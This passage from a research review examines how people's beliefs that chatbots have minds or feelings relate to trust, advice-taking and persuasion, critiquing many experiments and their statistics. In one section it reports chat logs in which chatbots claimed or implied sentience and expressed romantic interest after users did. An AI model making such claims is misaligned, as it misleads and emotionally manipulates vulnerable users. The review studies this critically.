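Each b is the change in the participant's rating when a passage scores one point higher on that cue and the same on the other seven. The equation predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. Self-reflection had a significant effect for 39 of them and emotion for 35, and both mostly raised the ratings. Knowledge had a significant effect for 39, but mostly lowered the ratings. Empathy made little difference, which fits Gray and colleagues' finding that recognising emotion belongs with thinking rather than feeling. The result for knowledge complicates persuasion research, because a persuasive message full of facts may make its source seem less conscious.

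These results are correlations across existing passages. Kang and colleagues did not add emotion to a passage while keeping the rest the same. The cues also overlap, because a passage in which the AI reflects on its own sadness scores on both emotion and self-reflection. They checked the overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a cue's variation that the other seven predict. All values were below 10, but a value just under 10 would mean an R² of almost 0.9. Participants rated only consciousness, so the ratings cannot show whether self-reflective passages also made the AI seem more intelligent or warmer.

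People responded differently to the same cue. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 participants into seven groups according to which cues affected their ratings most. Fluent language lowered perceived consciousness in one group and raised it in another. The groups averaged fewer than 12 people, so a new sample might produce different groups. But opposite responses are a problem for any manipulation check, because a more fluent chatbot could seem more conscious to some participants and less conscious to others without changing the average.

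Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, gave the same passages to nine language models, 30 times each. In 268 of the 270 runs, the pattern of ratings was closest to one of the seven human groups, the one that gives most weight to self-reflection. Researchers who pilot their materials on language models would therefore get ratings that represent that group and miss the other six.

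In ordinary conversation, these cues occur together. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tracked 14 human-like behaviours in four models, including claims about inner states, talk of having a body, and building a relationship with the user. Once a model had shown one of these behaviours, its next replies were more likely to contain others. The team also had 1,101 people talk to either a highly or a minimally human-like system, and people who talked to the highly human-like one saw it as more human-like. But the two systems differed in many behaviours, so the comparison does not show how much claims about feelings contributed.

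Even a small change to what a chatbot displays can alter several impressions. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed either no "thinking" before its replies or thoughts that emphasised emotional support or expertise. The conditions differed in how empathetic the chatbot seemed, how well participants felt understood, and how much they trusted it.

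The bundling of cues is most extreme in the chat logs that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes. Every user in that study treated a chatbot as sentient and expressed a romantic or platonic bond with it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages, and 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest itself. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these two behaviors in logs like these. The sentience claims are also partly responses to the user, so users who receive many of them probably differ from other users to begin with.

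A chatbot's claims to have a mind may not make users more likely to think it has one. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, simulated thousands of conversations with language models playing both sides. When they instructed the assistant to be sycophantic, it wrote as if it had a mind far more often, but the simulated users were no more likely to treat it as having one. Their responses depended instead on the kind of person the user model was playing. The share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant was 13.4 percentage points higher for users described as anxious about attachment.

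Simulated users are weak evidence about people, and the effect of attachment anxiety ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user. The measure also counted questions such as "What do you think?", which imply thinking more than feeling. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to check whether a chatbot's statements about itself have changed what participants believe.

### Steering a model to assert consciousness

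A researcher can also make a model claim consciousness by changing its internal activity. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, from July 2026, reports doing this with three small open models. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, on examples that affirmed or denied being conscious. Subtracting the average activation for denials from the average for affirmations gave them a direction, which they called the consciousness vector. They then added it to the model's activations at one layer while the model was answering questions:

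x′ = x + c × v

Here x is the original activation, v is the vector scaled to a length of 1, and c sets the strength. The researchers chose settings that had a large effect without making the output incoherent.

The models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 7.04 out of 10, and many other answers changed with it. Ratings of mind also rose for chatbots (from 2.41 to 6.95), other technology (1.88 to 6.82), natural things such as the ocean (2.26 to 6.99) and animals (4.04 to 7.54). The models' answers expressed more belief in God and the supernatural, and the average answer on whether there is life after death moved from −0.73 to +0.53 on a scale from −1 to +1. Answers about values, hope and well-being moved closer to those of human survey respondents. Ratings of human minds and scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs hardly changed.

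Suppose an experimenter had a steered and an unsteered model each try to change people's minds about assisted dying. Steering changed the model's answers about God and the afterlife, so it might well change the model's arguments too. Participants would then be responding to different arguments as well as to a machine that seemed more conscious. The researchers did not show the steered models' text to people, so we also don't know how much more feeling people would see in it. Kirk and colleagues did measure people's reactions when they steered a model's warmth over four weeks.

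### Arguing that digital minds can feel

The most direct way to change a belief is to argue against it, which a language model can do. In an online experiment, 400 US adults rated chimpanzees and "digital humans", which the instructions described as exact computer simulations of a person's body and brain. GPT-4o then had four rounds of conversation with each participant. It tried to convince some participants that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a biological human, and the rest that harming a chimpanzee would be as bad.

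People who discussed digital humans raised their average rating of a digital human's capacity to suffer from 53.7 to 63.7 out of 100, of how bad it would be to harm one from 44.4 to 56.9, and of its intelligence from 76.6 to 80.3. All three changes were significantly larger than among people who had discussed chimpanzees. But at the end participants saw their earlier answers and could revise them, which made the experiment's purpose fairly obvious. Some may have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. They were also judging imaginary simulated people, and might be harder to convince about a chatbot.

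The result still matters for the main question, because here persuasion caused the change in perceived sentience. Some people may be easier for chatbots to persuade on any topic. If a chatbot argues that digital minds can feel, these people will be more likely to believe it, and also more likely to accept what it says about taxes or vaccines. A survey would then find that people who see feelings in AI are easier to persuade, even if that belief had no effect on how easily they were persuaded.

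For the same reason, a conversation of this kind would be a poor experimental treatment. Participants rated GPT-4o 6.43 out of 7 for respectfulness, and many changed their answers after talking to it. A pleasant debate that ends in agreement could make them more receptive to the next argument, whatever they now thought about digital feelings.

### The treatments compared

None of the treatments found so far changes perceived sentience alone.

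| Treatment | Change in perceived feeling | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' companion video | Emotional capacities: 1.62 to 2.15 out of 7 | Cognitive capacities rose equally, and human-likeness rose too |
| Pauketat and colleagues' description of Corion as sentient | Sentience: 6 to 69 out of 100 | Perceived autonomy rose by about 37 points, moral consideration rose slightly, and threat rose in one of three experiments |
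| Self-reflective or emotional text, as scored by Kang and colleagues | Higher consciousness ratings from many readers, but not all | Unknown, since readers rated only consciousness |
| Steering a model to assert consciousness | Unknown in people | The model's answers about animals, God, the afterlife and values |
| Four rounds of argument with GPT-4o | Capacity to suffer: 53.7 to 63.7 out of 100 | Perceived intelligence rose by 3.7 points and the badness of harm by 12.5 |

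Some treatments raise perceived feelings more selectively than others. The companion video raised emotional and cognitive ratings equally, while the conversation with GPT-4o raised perceived capacity to suffer nearly three times as much as perceived intelligence. The descriptions of Corion that specified both traits were more selective still, with an effect on perceived sentience at least six times their effect on perceived autonomy, measured in standard deviations. But nobody in those experiments talked to Corion. People who have just spent ten minutes with a real chatbot have formed an impression of it, and may not believe a paragraph that contradicts that impression.

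## Trust: do people who see a mind take more advice?

The usual hypothesis is that people who see a mind in a machine will trust it and therefore take more of its advice. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that crediting an AI system with mental states and cognitive abilities might lead people to rely too much on its advice and emotional support. *Generative Confidants* (2026) raises a similar worry that people who turn to AI for comfort may trust it blindly if they believe it is capable of real human closeness.

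Seeing a mind in an AI system can mean seeing intelligence or seeing feelings, and these may affect trust differently. Trusting an adviser can mean expecting it to be competent or to mean well. Intelligence is a reason to expect competence, while a capacity for feeling is at most a reason to expect goodwill, because a being that feels nothing cannot care what happens to the user. If this is right, perceived intelligence should matter most for advice about facts, and perceived feelings mainly for advice on personal questions.

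### Cars, avatars and unreliable advisers

The hypothesis comes from research on older machines. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a self-driving car, and others had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The researchers then staged a crash that was almost impossible to avoid. They took calmness as a sign of trust, combining the change in heart rate with observers' ratings of how startled each person looked. On this measure, people in the car called Iris trusted it more than people in the plain self-driving car (d = 0.68). They also thought it had more of a mind (d = 0.65).

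However, Waytz and colleagues asked people how smart the car was, how well it could "feel what was happening around ...", and how well it could anticipate events and plan a route. "Feel" means sensing traffic, and the other three questions are about thinking. The experiment therefore supports a link between perceived intelligence and trust. Waytz and colleagues predicted this link because they defined trust as confidence in the car's competence. The car's voice may also have soothed people directly. In the plain self-driving car, the experimenter read out a similar script instead.

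De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, ran three experiments in which participants received increasingly unreliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, especially when participants were more uncertain. In a later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell from 100% to zero, and there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

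*More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019) also compared a computer, a virtual character and a human, this time as partners in a cooperative task. Participants said they trusted the more human-like partners more, but they did not take more of these partners' advice. Only the quality of the advice affected how often they took it.

These studies may disagree partly because they varied different things. The scoping review *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI* found that researchers had measured anthropomorphism very inconsistently. Replacing a computer with an avatar or a person also changes much more than whether the adviser seems to feel.

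### Taking advice from ChatGPT

Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 participants to rate ChatGPT on intelligence and on experience, and compared each rating with how much the participants took its advice. Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each answer, they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. These choices came from one of ten people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control the accuracy and format of the advice.

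Participants disagreed with the advice on 38.6% of questions, or about 15 each, and switched to it 58.3% of those times. Switching barely changed their accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%. This is unsurprising because the advice was about as accurate as they were, at 62.5%. When two equally accurate sources disagree on a two-choice question, each has an even chance of being right.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious took its advice slightly less often (r = −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.00). Colombatto and colleagues also predicted advice-taking from the ratings of intelligence (I) and experience (E) together. Their equation was, with b₀ a constant,

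advice-taking (%) = b₀ + 0.31 × I − 1.04 × E + 0.01 × I × E

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more advice, and people who credited it with more experience took less. The experience coefficient of −1.04 seems to apply only to someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, because the model includes an interaction term between the two ratings. At the average intelligence rating of 59, the slope for experience is −1.04 + 0.01 × 59, or about −0.45, so an extra 10 points of experience would go with about 4 or 5 percentage points less advice-taking. This estimate is rough because the published 0.01 is rounded, and the slope could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7.

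The researchers suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased, which would make people doubt its facts. The consciousness rating reflects both experience and intelligence, so its weak correlation with advice-taking may result from two opposing influences.

### What the Bayes factors show

The study's abstract reports "strong evidence against a positive correlation" between consciousness ratings and advice-taking. This claim rests on a Bayes factor, a ratio that measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were about 50 times as probable if the true correlation was zero as if it was positive. When zero was compared with a correlation in either direction, the ratio was only about 2 to 1 in favour of zero, which is weak evidence. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people who see more consciousness take more advice, but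 it provides little evidence about whether they take less.

The ratio of 50 depends on how large a positive correlation is assumed. The researchers used a default setting that treated every correlation from 0 to 1 as equally likely in advance, including very strong ones that few people would have predicted. Against a correlation of exactly 0.05, the ratio would be about 13, and against 0.02 it would be a little over 2. A tiny positive correlation is still possible, but it would have little practical importance.

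Colombatto and colleagues also extended their study after seeing its results. They planned for 200 participants but found the data inconclusive, so they registered a plan to add people in batches until the Bayes factor for a correlation in either direction was below 0.3 or above 3, or until they had 500. They reached 500 without crossing either threshold, and 410 remained after exclusions. Extending a study this way makes a significant finding more likely to arise by chance, so the p-value of 0.043 for the negative correlation deserves little weight. The case against a positive correlation is less vulnerable to this problem, because the extension also made a positive correlation more likely to appear by chance, and none did.

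The companion-app users who tended to give ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings also took its advice less often, but their habits or preferences may explain both. If so, making someone else believe that ChatGPT is conscious would not make them take less of its advice.

### Changing the belief at random

Chen and colleagues avoided that problem in their second study by randomly assigning 604 US adults to watch the companion, tool or machine video, or no video. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer, for example, included the claims that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the government had completely banned diving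 there.

The companion video again raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities, but participants agreed with Theta about equally often whichever video they had seen.

| Video | Agreement with Theta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 71.5% to 80.5% |
| Machine | 75.1% | 69.6% to 79.9% |
| Tool | 74.4% | 68.9% to 79.3% |
| Companion | 76.6% | 71.3% to 81.1% |

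The machine video did make people less likely to accept Theta's self-contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57.1% of them, compared with 62.3% across all participants. This probably had little to do with seeing less of a mind, since the video had not lowered ratings of mental capacities in the first study. The video's explanation of next-word prediction may have helped viewers understand why fluent text can contradict itself.

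### How large an effect could go unnoticed

The companion group agreed with Theta 0.8 percentage points more often than the group that saw no video. If we treat the two groups' confidence intervals as independent, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly −6 to +7 points. This is, if anything, slightly too wide, because both groups answered questions from the same set. Chen and colleagues can therefore rule out a 10-point increase in agreement from the video, but not a 5-point increase.

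Agreement is also an imprecise measure of advice-taking, because participants did not commit to an answer before they read Theta's. Someone who would have chosen the same answer anyway still counted as agreeing. If half the answers would have matched Theta's anyway, a 7-point rise in agreement would mean a 14-point rise in how often participants followed Theta on the other half.

The bigger limitation is that the video changed people's beliefs only slightly. The 0.53-point rise in emotional ratings in the first study was only about 9% of the scale, while the description of Corion as sentient moved readers' ratings by about 64% of the scale, seven times as far. If agreement rose in proportion to belief, the 7-point upper limit on the video's effect would become about 50 points for a change in belief as large as Corion's. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about people who come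 to believe strongly that a chatbot feels.

The video also changed perceived intelligence, but even the effect of that change on agreement should have been hard to detect in this experiment. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that each extra point on the 7-point cognitive scale raised the odds of agreeing with Theta by about 18%. A rise of 0.53 points, as in the first study, would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. Emotional ratings did not reliably predict agreement. This fits the results for ChatGPT, where people took more advice if they saw more intelligence in it, but not if they saw more feeling.

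### Saying and doing

In Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they took slightly less of it. For trust in its advice on the population questions, the correlation was only 0.11, and the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. Many studies of anthropomorphism only ask people how much they trust a machine. If this study had done the same, readers could have wrongly concluded that people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT took more of its advice.

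People who said they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general took more of it (r = 0.41). If general trust were the only link between perceived consciousness and advice-taking, the correlation between those two would be about +0.10, the product of their correlations with trust. It was −0.10, so either something else linked to perceived consciousness reduced advice-taking, or the trust that goes with perceived consciousness is not the kind that leads people to take advice about populations. Some people may also tend to give high ratings to everything, which would make consciousness and trust ratings correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

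Chen and colleagues' two studies show a similar mismatch between trust and agreement. In the first, companion viewers reported less trust than tool viewers, which would lead us to expect less agreement. In the second, companion viewers agreed with Theta slightly more often than tool viewers, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk to a chatbot about everyday subjects such as food. Some versions had a human name, an informal style and varying response times, some were warm and empathetic, and some had all of these features. Participants then played a trust game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The game had real monetary rewards, which gave participants a reason to act on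 the trust they really had.

The most human-like version received almost as many points as the least human-like one (d = 0.002). An equivalence test ruled out differences larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is better evidence of no effect than a non-significant result alone. However, human-like design raised stated trust in Brazil, while one version lowered it in Japan. The design had no significant effect on how conscious, intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed. The experiment shows that people can find a chatbot more human-like without trusting it more, but it does not test what happens when they think it has feelings.

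Warm language did not make an AI assistant more persuasive in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The researchers asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. The assistant then gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts, adding greetings, praise and emojis in some conditions. The researchers measured persuasion by the change in people's confidence in the experts. The warm language made the assistant less persuasive unless it also tailored its explanations to people's work or hobbies. The warm language had no detectable effect on people's decisions. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded by it and more likely to follow it, but there was no sign that warmth affected persuasion through trust. The warm version resembled a cheerful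 customer service agent, a style that may not suggest feelings at all.

### Moral and personal advice

Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study answered questions that do not require feelings, such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany, and they faced no penalty for taking bad advice. The researchers suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their videos might have different effects in more personal or higher-stakes situations.

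Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a moral choice involving real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92). But donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant.

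Greater trust in ChatGPT had little chance to produce different donations here, because ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for the humans. ChatGPT also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, so it usually gave participants little reason to change their plans. Still, if participants had closely followed the amounts ChatGPT suggested, they should have donated more than the group without advice, and they did not.

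Participants trusted the human advisers less than ChatGPT, even though the humans had feelings. This held even among participants who believed that their human adviser was human, according to Maier and colleagues. ChatGPT wrote eight times as many words, shared more facts and gave more reasons, so the result does not show that feelings reduce trust. It suggests that an impression of knowledge and effort can matter more than an adviser's feelings, even in a moral decision.

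*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of seeming to feel from the effect of seeming to understand. The researchers had 115 people talk to chatbots about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. For about half the participants, they varied the cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling) in the chatbot's replies. More cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point on a 7-point scale. More affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human-like by about the same amount, but had no detectable effect on trust.

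For the other participants, the researchers varied warmth and competence. Trust was 2.3 points higher for the most competent chatbot than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the least warm. Kadambi and colleagues found that personal subjects such as relationships made a chatbot seem more human-like and made people feel more connected to it, but the subject explained little of the variation in their ratings. The participants were mostly students, and the study measured what they thought of the chatbots, not whether they acted on the advice. It also did not ask whether they believed the chatbot really shared their emotions.

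Some evidence points the other way. The researcher Nijssen, who studied how people respond to robots in moral dilemmas, told Innovation Origins that people trust a robot more in difficult decisions when they perceive it as having feelings. One would expect goodwill to matter more than factual knowledge in such decisions. But the interview gives no numbers for the claim about trust, and a robot may also influence people through sympathy if they want to protect it.

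The wording of advice may matter more to people who are unsure what to do. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis, gave 108 people four moral dilemmas and asked for a judgement before and after advice from a chatbot. The chatbot was neutral, expressed care, or spoke as if it and the user faced the problem together. Oleksa measured the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the chatbot's recommendation that a participant moved:

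weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (recommendation − first judgement)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The three versions did not differ overall. But among people who had been unsure of their first judgement, the caring chatbot had more influence than the neutral one. De Visser and colleagues had also found that human-like advisers had a greater advantage when people were uncertain.

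Oleksa found this pattern only in an exploratory analysis, with about 36 people in each condition, only some of whom were unsure. The manipulation checks also failed. Participants did not notice much difference between the chatbots, so perceived feelings are unlikely to explain the result. A larger study of undecided people would still be useful, since many people take a personal problem to a chatbot because they do not know what to do.

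## Resistance: do people argue back less with a machine than with a mind?

Resistance could be one reason people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice. On this hypothesis, people are less wary of a machine that seems to want nothing, and seeing feelings in it makes them more wary.

Reactance is the irritation and counterarguing people show when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a persuader with fewer social cues provoked less reactance. It also notes that giving way to another person can be embarrassing, but few people worry about what a computer thinks of them, and that many people assume machines are neutral.

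Researchers have tested the hypothesis by changing only the source label and keeping the text, or the model that writes it, the same. Most of these experiments compare the labels "human" and "AI", which can show whether people resist a mind more than a machine.

### A partner who might change their mind

The best support for the hypothesis comes from a series of live-conversation experiments that Tomaino ran with S. Jung and describes in *From People to Prompts* (2026). Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening, with a language model that argued against their view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They disagreed less openly, used fewer negations and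 words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less likely than humans to change its position in response to an argument. Many said that an AI cannot genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position is effectively hard-coded. People find it satisfying to change another person's mind, so they make the effort with a human but not with an AI.

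That effort also strengthens the arguer's own view. Suppose someone says that morning exercise gives them energy, and someone else objects that evening exercise relieves stress. To keep arguing, the first person has to think of another reason to exercise in the morning, and each new reason makes them more sure of their view. A person who just listens doesn't build up this defence.

Several variations fit the explanation. Tomaino reports that people argued more with the AI after learning it could change its mind, and that its persuasive advantage then shrank. The same happened when the researchers asked participants to try to persuade their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

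The variation in persuadability is the most useful one because participants still thought they were talking to an AI, and only their beliefs about it had changed. But being open to argument is different from having feelings. People expect a spreadsheet to change its answer when they correct an input, without thinking that it feels anything. The instruction may also have made the AI seem less certain or less knowledgeable, which could have encouraged people to argue. Perceived knowledge might explain part of the original result, since an AI probably seems better informed than a random participant.

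Tomaino's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The topic also matters, because few people have much at stake in the timing of exercise. Someone defending a belief they care about may argue with any opponent, even one that can't change its mind.

### Willingness to hear the other side

Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found a similar advantage for AI with written messages about politics. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes their four experiments, in which people read arguments against their own position on an issue such as vaccination. Everyone read the same arguments, but some thought a person had written them and others thought an AI had. People were more receptive when they thought the source was an AI. They were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more information, and felt less hostile towards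 the other side.

This seems to conflict with Tomaino's finding that the advantage disappears when people cannot reply, but the two teams measured different things. Someone can listen to an opposing argument, pass it on and think better of the people who make it without changing their mind. The experiments on openness therefore show that an AI label can lower people's resistance, but not that it makes them easier to persuade.

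Tormala gives three reasons why people might be more open to an AI: they think it has no intention to persuade, is not inherently biased, and has access to a great deal of information. None of these is about feelings. A chatbot could seem to feel sad or pleased and still seem well informed and impartial about vaccination.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which randomly paired people to debate a human or GPT-4, found another sign of lower resistance to machines. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, participants who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to change their opinions, perhaps because an AI seems less threatening or less emotionally invested. But the researchers did not assign this belief at random. Being persuaded may have caused the belief, because someone who has just lost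 an argument may prefer to think that a machine won it.

### The same message with no difference

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on written text, with 1,601 Americans. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), they asked people to read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and attributed it to "an expert AI model", a human policy expert or nobody. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more.

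An AI label could therefore have made these messages only slightly more persuasive than a human label did. Participants ignoring the labels is unlikely to explain the result, because 92% of those who saw a label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who failed the label checks, the estimate moved further in favour of the human label, to 1.82 points, but was still not statistically significant.

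This result is consistent with Tomaino's theory, which predicts no difference when people cannot answer back. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people have firm views about, so participants had little to defend. Resistance to a human persuader should be strongest when the message contradicts something the reader already believes.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested that case in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025). They asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers described the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, and the label had no significant effect on either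 drop.

The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. This figure compares a simple statistical model with one that has six extra terms, covering the label, the AI's conversational style and their interactions. A Bayes factor tends to penalise a model for every term that doesn't help it predict the data. If all six terms contributed equally, each would account for a factor of only about 9, which is reasonable evidence against an effect of the label but much weaker than the combined figure.

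One weakness of the study is the label "expert", which could also describe an AI. In a later comment, 45% of the people who saw this label clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. So between 45% and 79% of them thought they were talking to a person. If believing this had changed persuasion by 4 points, the two groups would have differed by only about 2 to 3 points. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result, but this check is imperfect because the conversation itself may have influenced their suspicions.

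Boissin and colleagues also looked for differences in how people wrote. Participants used a slightly narrower vocabulary with the "AI", but their use of words that connect arguments did not differ significantly. This is a problem for Tomaino's theory, because those words should become rarer if people argue less with an AI.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) also suggests that the source matters little. Its 200 participants, who discussed controversial policies in Hebrew, adopted the views of language models and humans to a similar extent. However, the models and humans may have used different arguments, so the study compared more than the effect of the source.

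A label can also change what people believe about a machine without suggesting that it is human. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 US adults debated a chatbot about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. The label had no significant effect on this change or on how much participants counterargued, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference in attitude change larger than 0.28 standard deviations.

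The label did change one belief relevant to perceived sentience. Before the conversation, people had less "human-like trust" in the Chinese chatbot (d = 0.26). The trust scale includes whether the chatbot "likely cares about our well-being". People apparently saw somewhat less goodwill in the Chinese chatbot but still found it as persuasive as the American one. However, the difference in trust was small, and a larger one might have had a noticeable effect on persuasion.

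Liu and colleagues also found a pattern like the one for advice from ChatGPT. Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more trust in its abilities changed their attitudes more (β = 0.24), while those with more human-like trust changed them less (β = −0.28). Each coefficient is the change in attitude, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of trust when the other predictors are held constant. The researchers call the pattern tentative. It appeared in only one of four groups, and this kind of analysis can produce opposite signs when two predictors are strongly correlated.

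### When a human label persuades more

Ballot and colleagues found that a chatbot was less persuasive when it was labelled as an AI than when it was labelled as a human, the opposite of what they had expected. They recruited people with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Participants in one group thought they were debating an AI, and those in another thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 points with the human label, and barely changed in the control group.

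After the conversation, participants rated their own counterarguing with statements such as "I found myself looking for flaws". People who thought they were talking to an AI reported slightly more counterarguing, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). They also found their partner more threatening to their freedom, the opposite of what the reactance hypothesis predicts.

The largest difference was in perceived neutrality, with participants rating the "human" 0.68 points more neutral than the "AI" on a 7-point scale. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect could pass through another variable, perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points by which the human label increased persuasion. But Ballot and colleagues measured neutrality after the debate, so people may have called their partner neutral because it had convinced them.

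The gap between the labels may also be too large because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who saw the human label. Including them would have reduced the gap from about 6 points to 4 if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to under 2 if they had not changed their minds at all. The excluded participants resembled the others in age, education and initial confidence, but suspicious people may well be harder to persuade.

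The tone of the replies is another complication. A second copy of the model rewrote them to sound human-like under both labels, which made them less polite. This tone may have seemed natural from a journalist but odd or pushy from a chatbot.

People also judge messages to be less persuasive when they are labelled as coming from an AI. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, showed 199 British adults a short conversation in which a fictional man sees a post about an invented stomach medicine. Participants then guessed how likely he was to take it. The average answer was 56 out of 100 if an AI had generated the post and 71 if an average UK citizen had written it. With expert sources, the average rose to 77 for a medical doctor but only to 57 for an AI trained on medical data.

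These answers show how people expect Robert to react, and people may not know how they would react themselves. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages did not necessarily match how much the messages changed attitudes. Also, an "AI-generated post" praising a medicine sounds like spam, whereas a chatbot at least seems to be answering the person using it.

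The source that an AI is compared with can matter as much as the AI label. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues of messages promoting vaccination. When people did not know the source, they preferred AI-written messages to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but when they knew it, they preferred the CDC's. They may have been responding to the authority of a national health agency rather than to whether a person or a machine wrote the message. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews work by Ji and Zhang, who found that an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly made up for this.

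### Why the findings differ

The main experiments differ in format, topic and the kind of human that participants imagined.

| Study | What participants received | Labels compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Live chat about everyday opinions | AI or another participant | AI label more persuasive |
| Lu, Tormala and Duhachek | Written arguments against their own view | AI or person | More openness with AI label |
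| Gallegos and colleagues | Written message on a little-discussed policy | Expert AI, human expert or none | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Live chat about a doubtful belief | AI or "expert" | No significant difference |
| Liu and colleagues | Live chat about surveillance or social media | American or Chinese AI | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Live chat about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | AI, or a student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human label more persuasive |
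| Teigen and colleagues | Written dialogue about a fictional person | AI, citizen or professional | Human label rated more persuasive |

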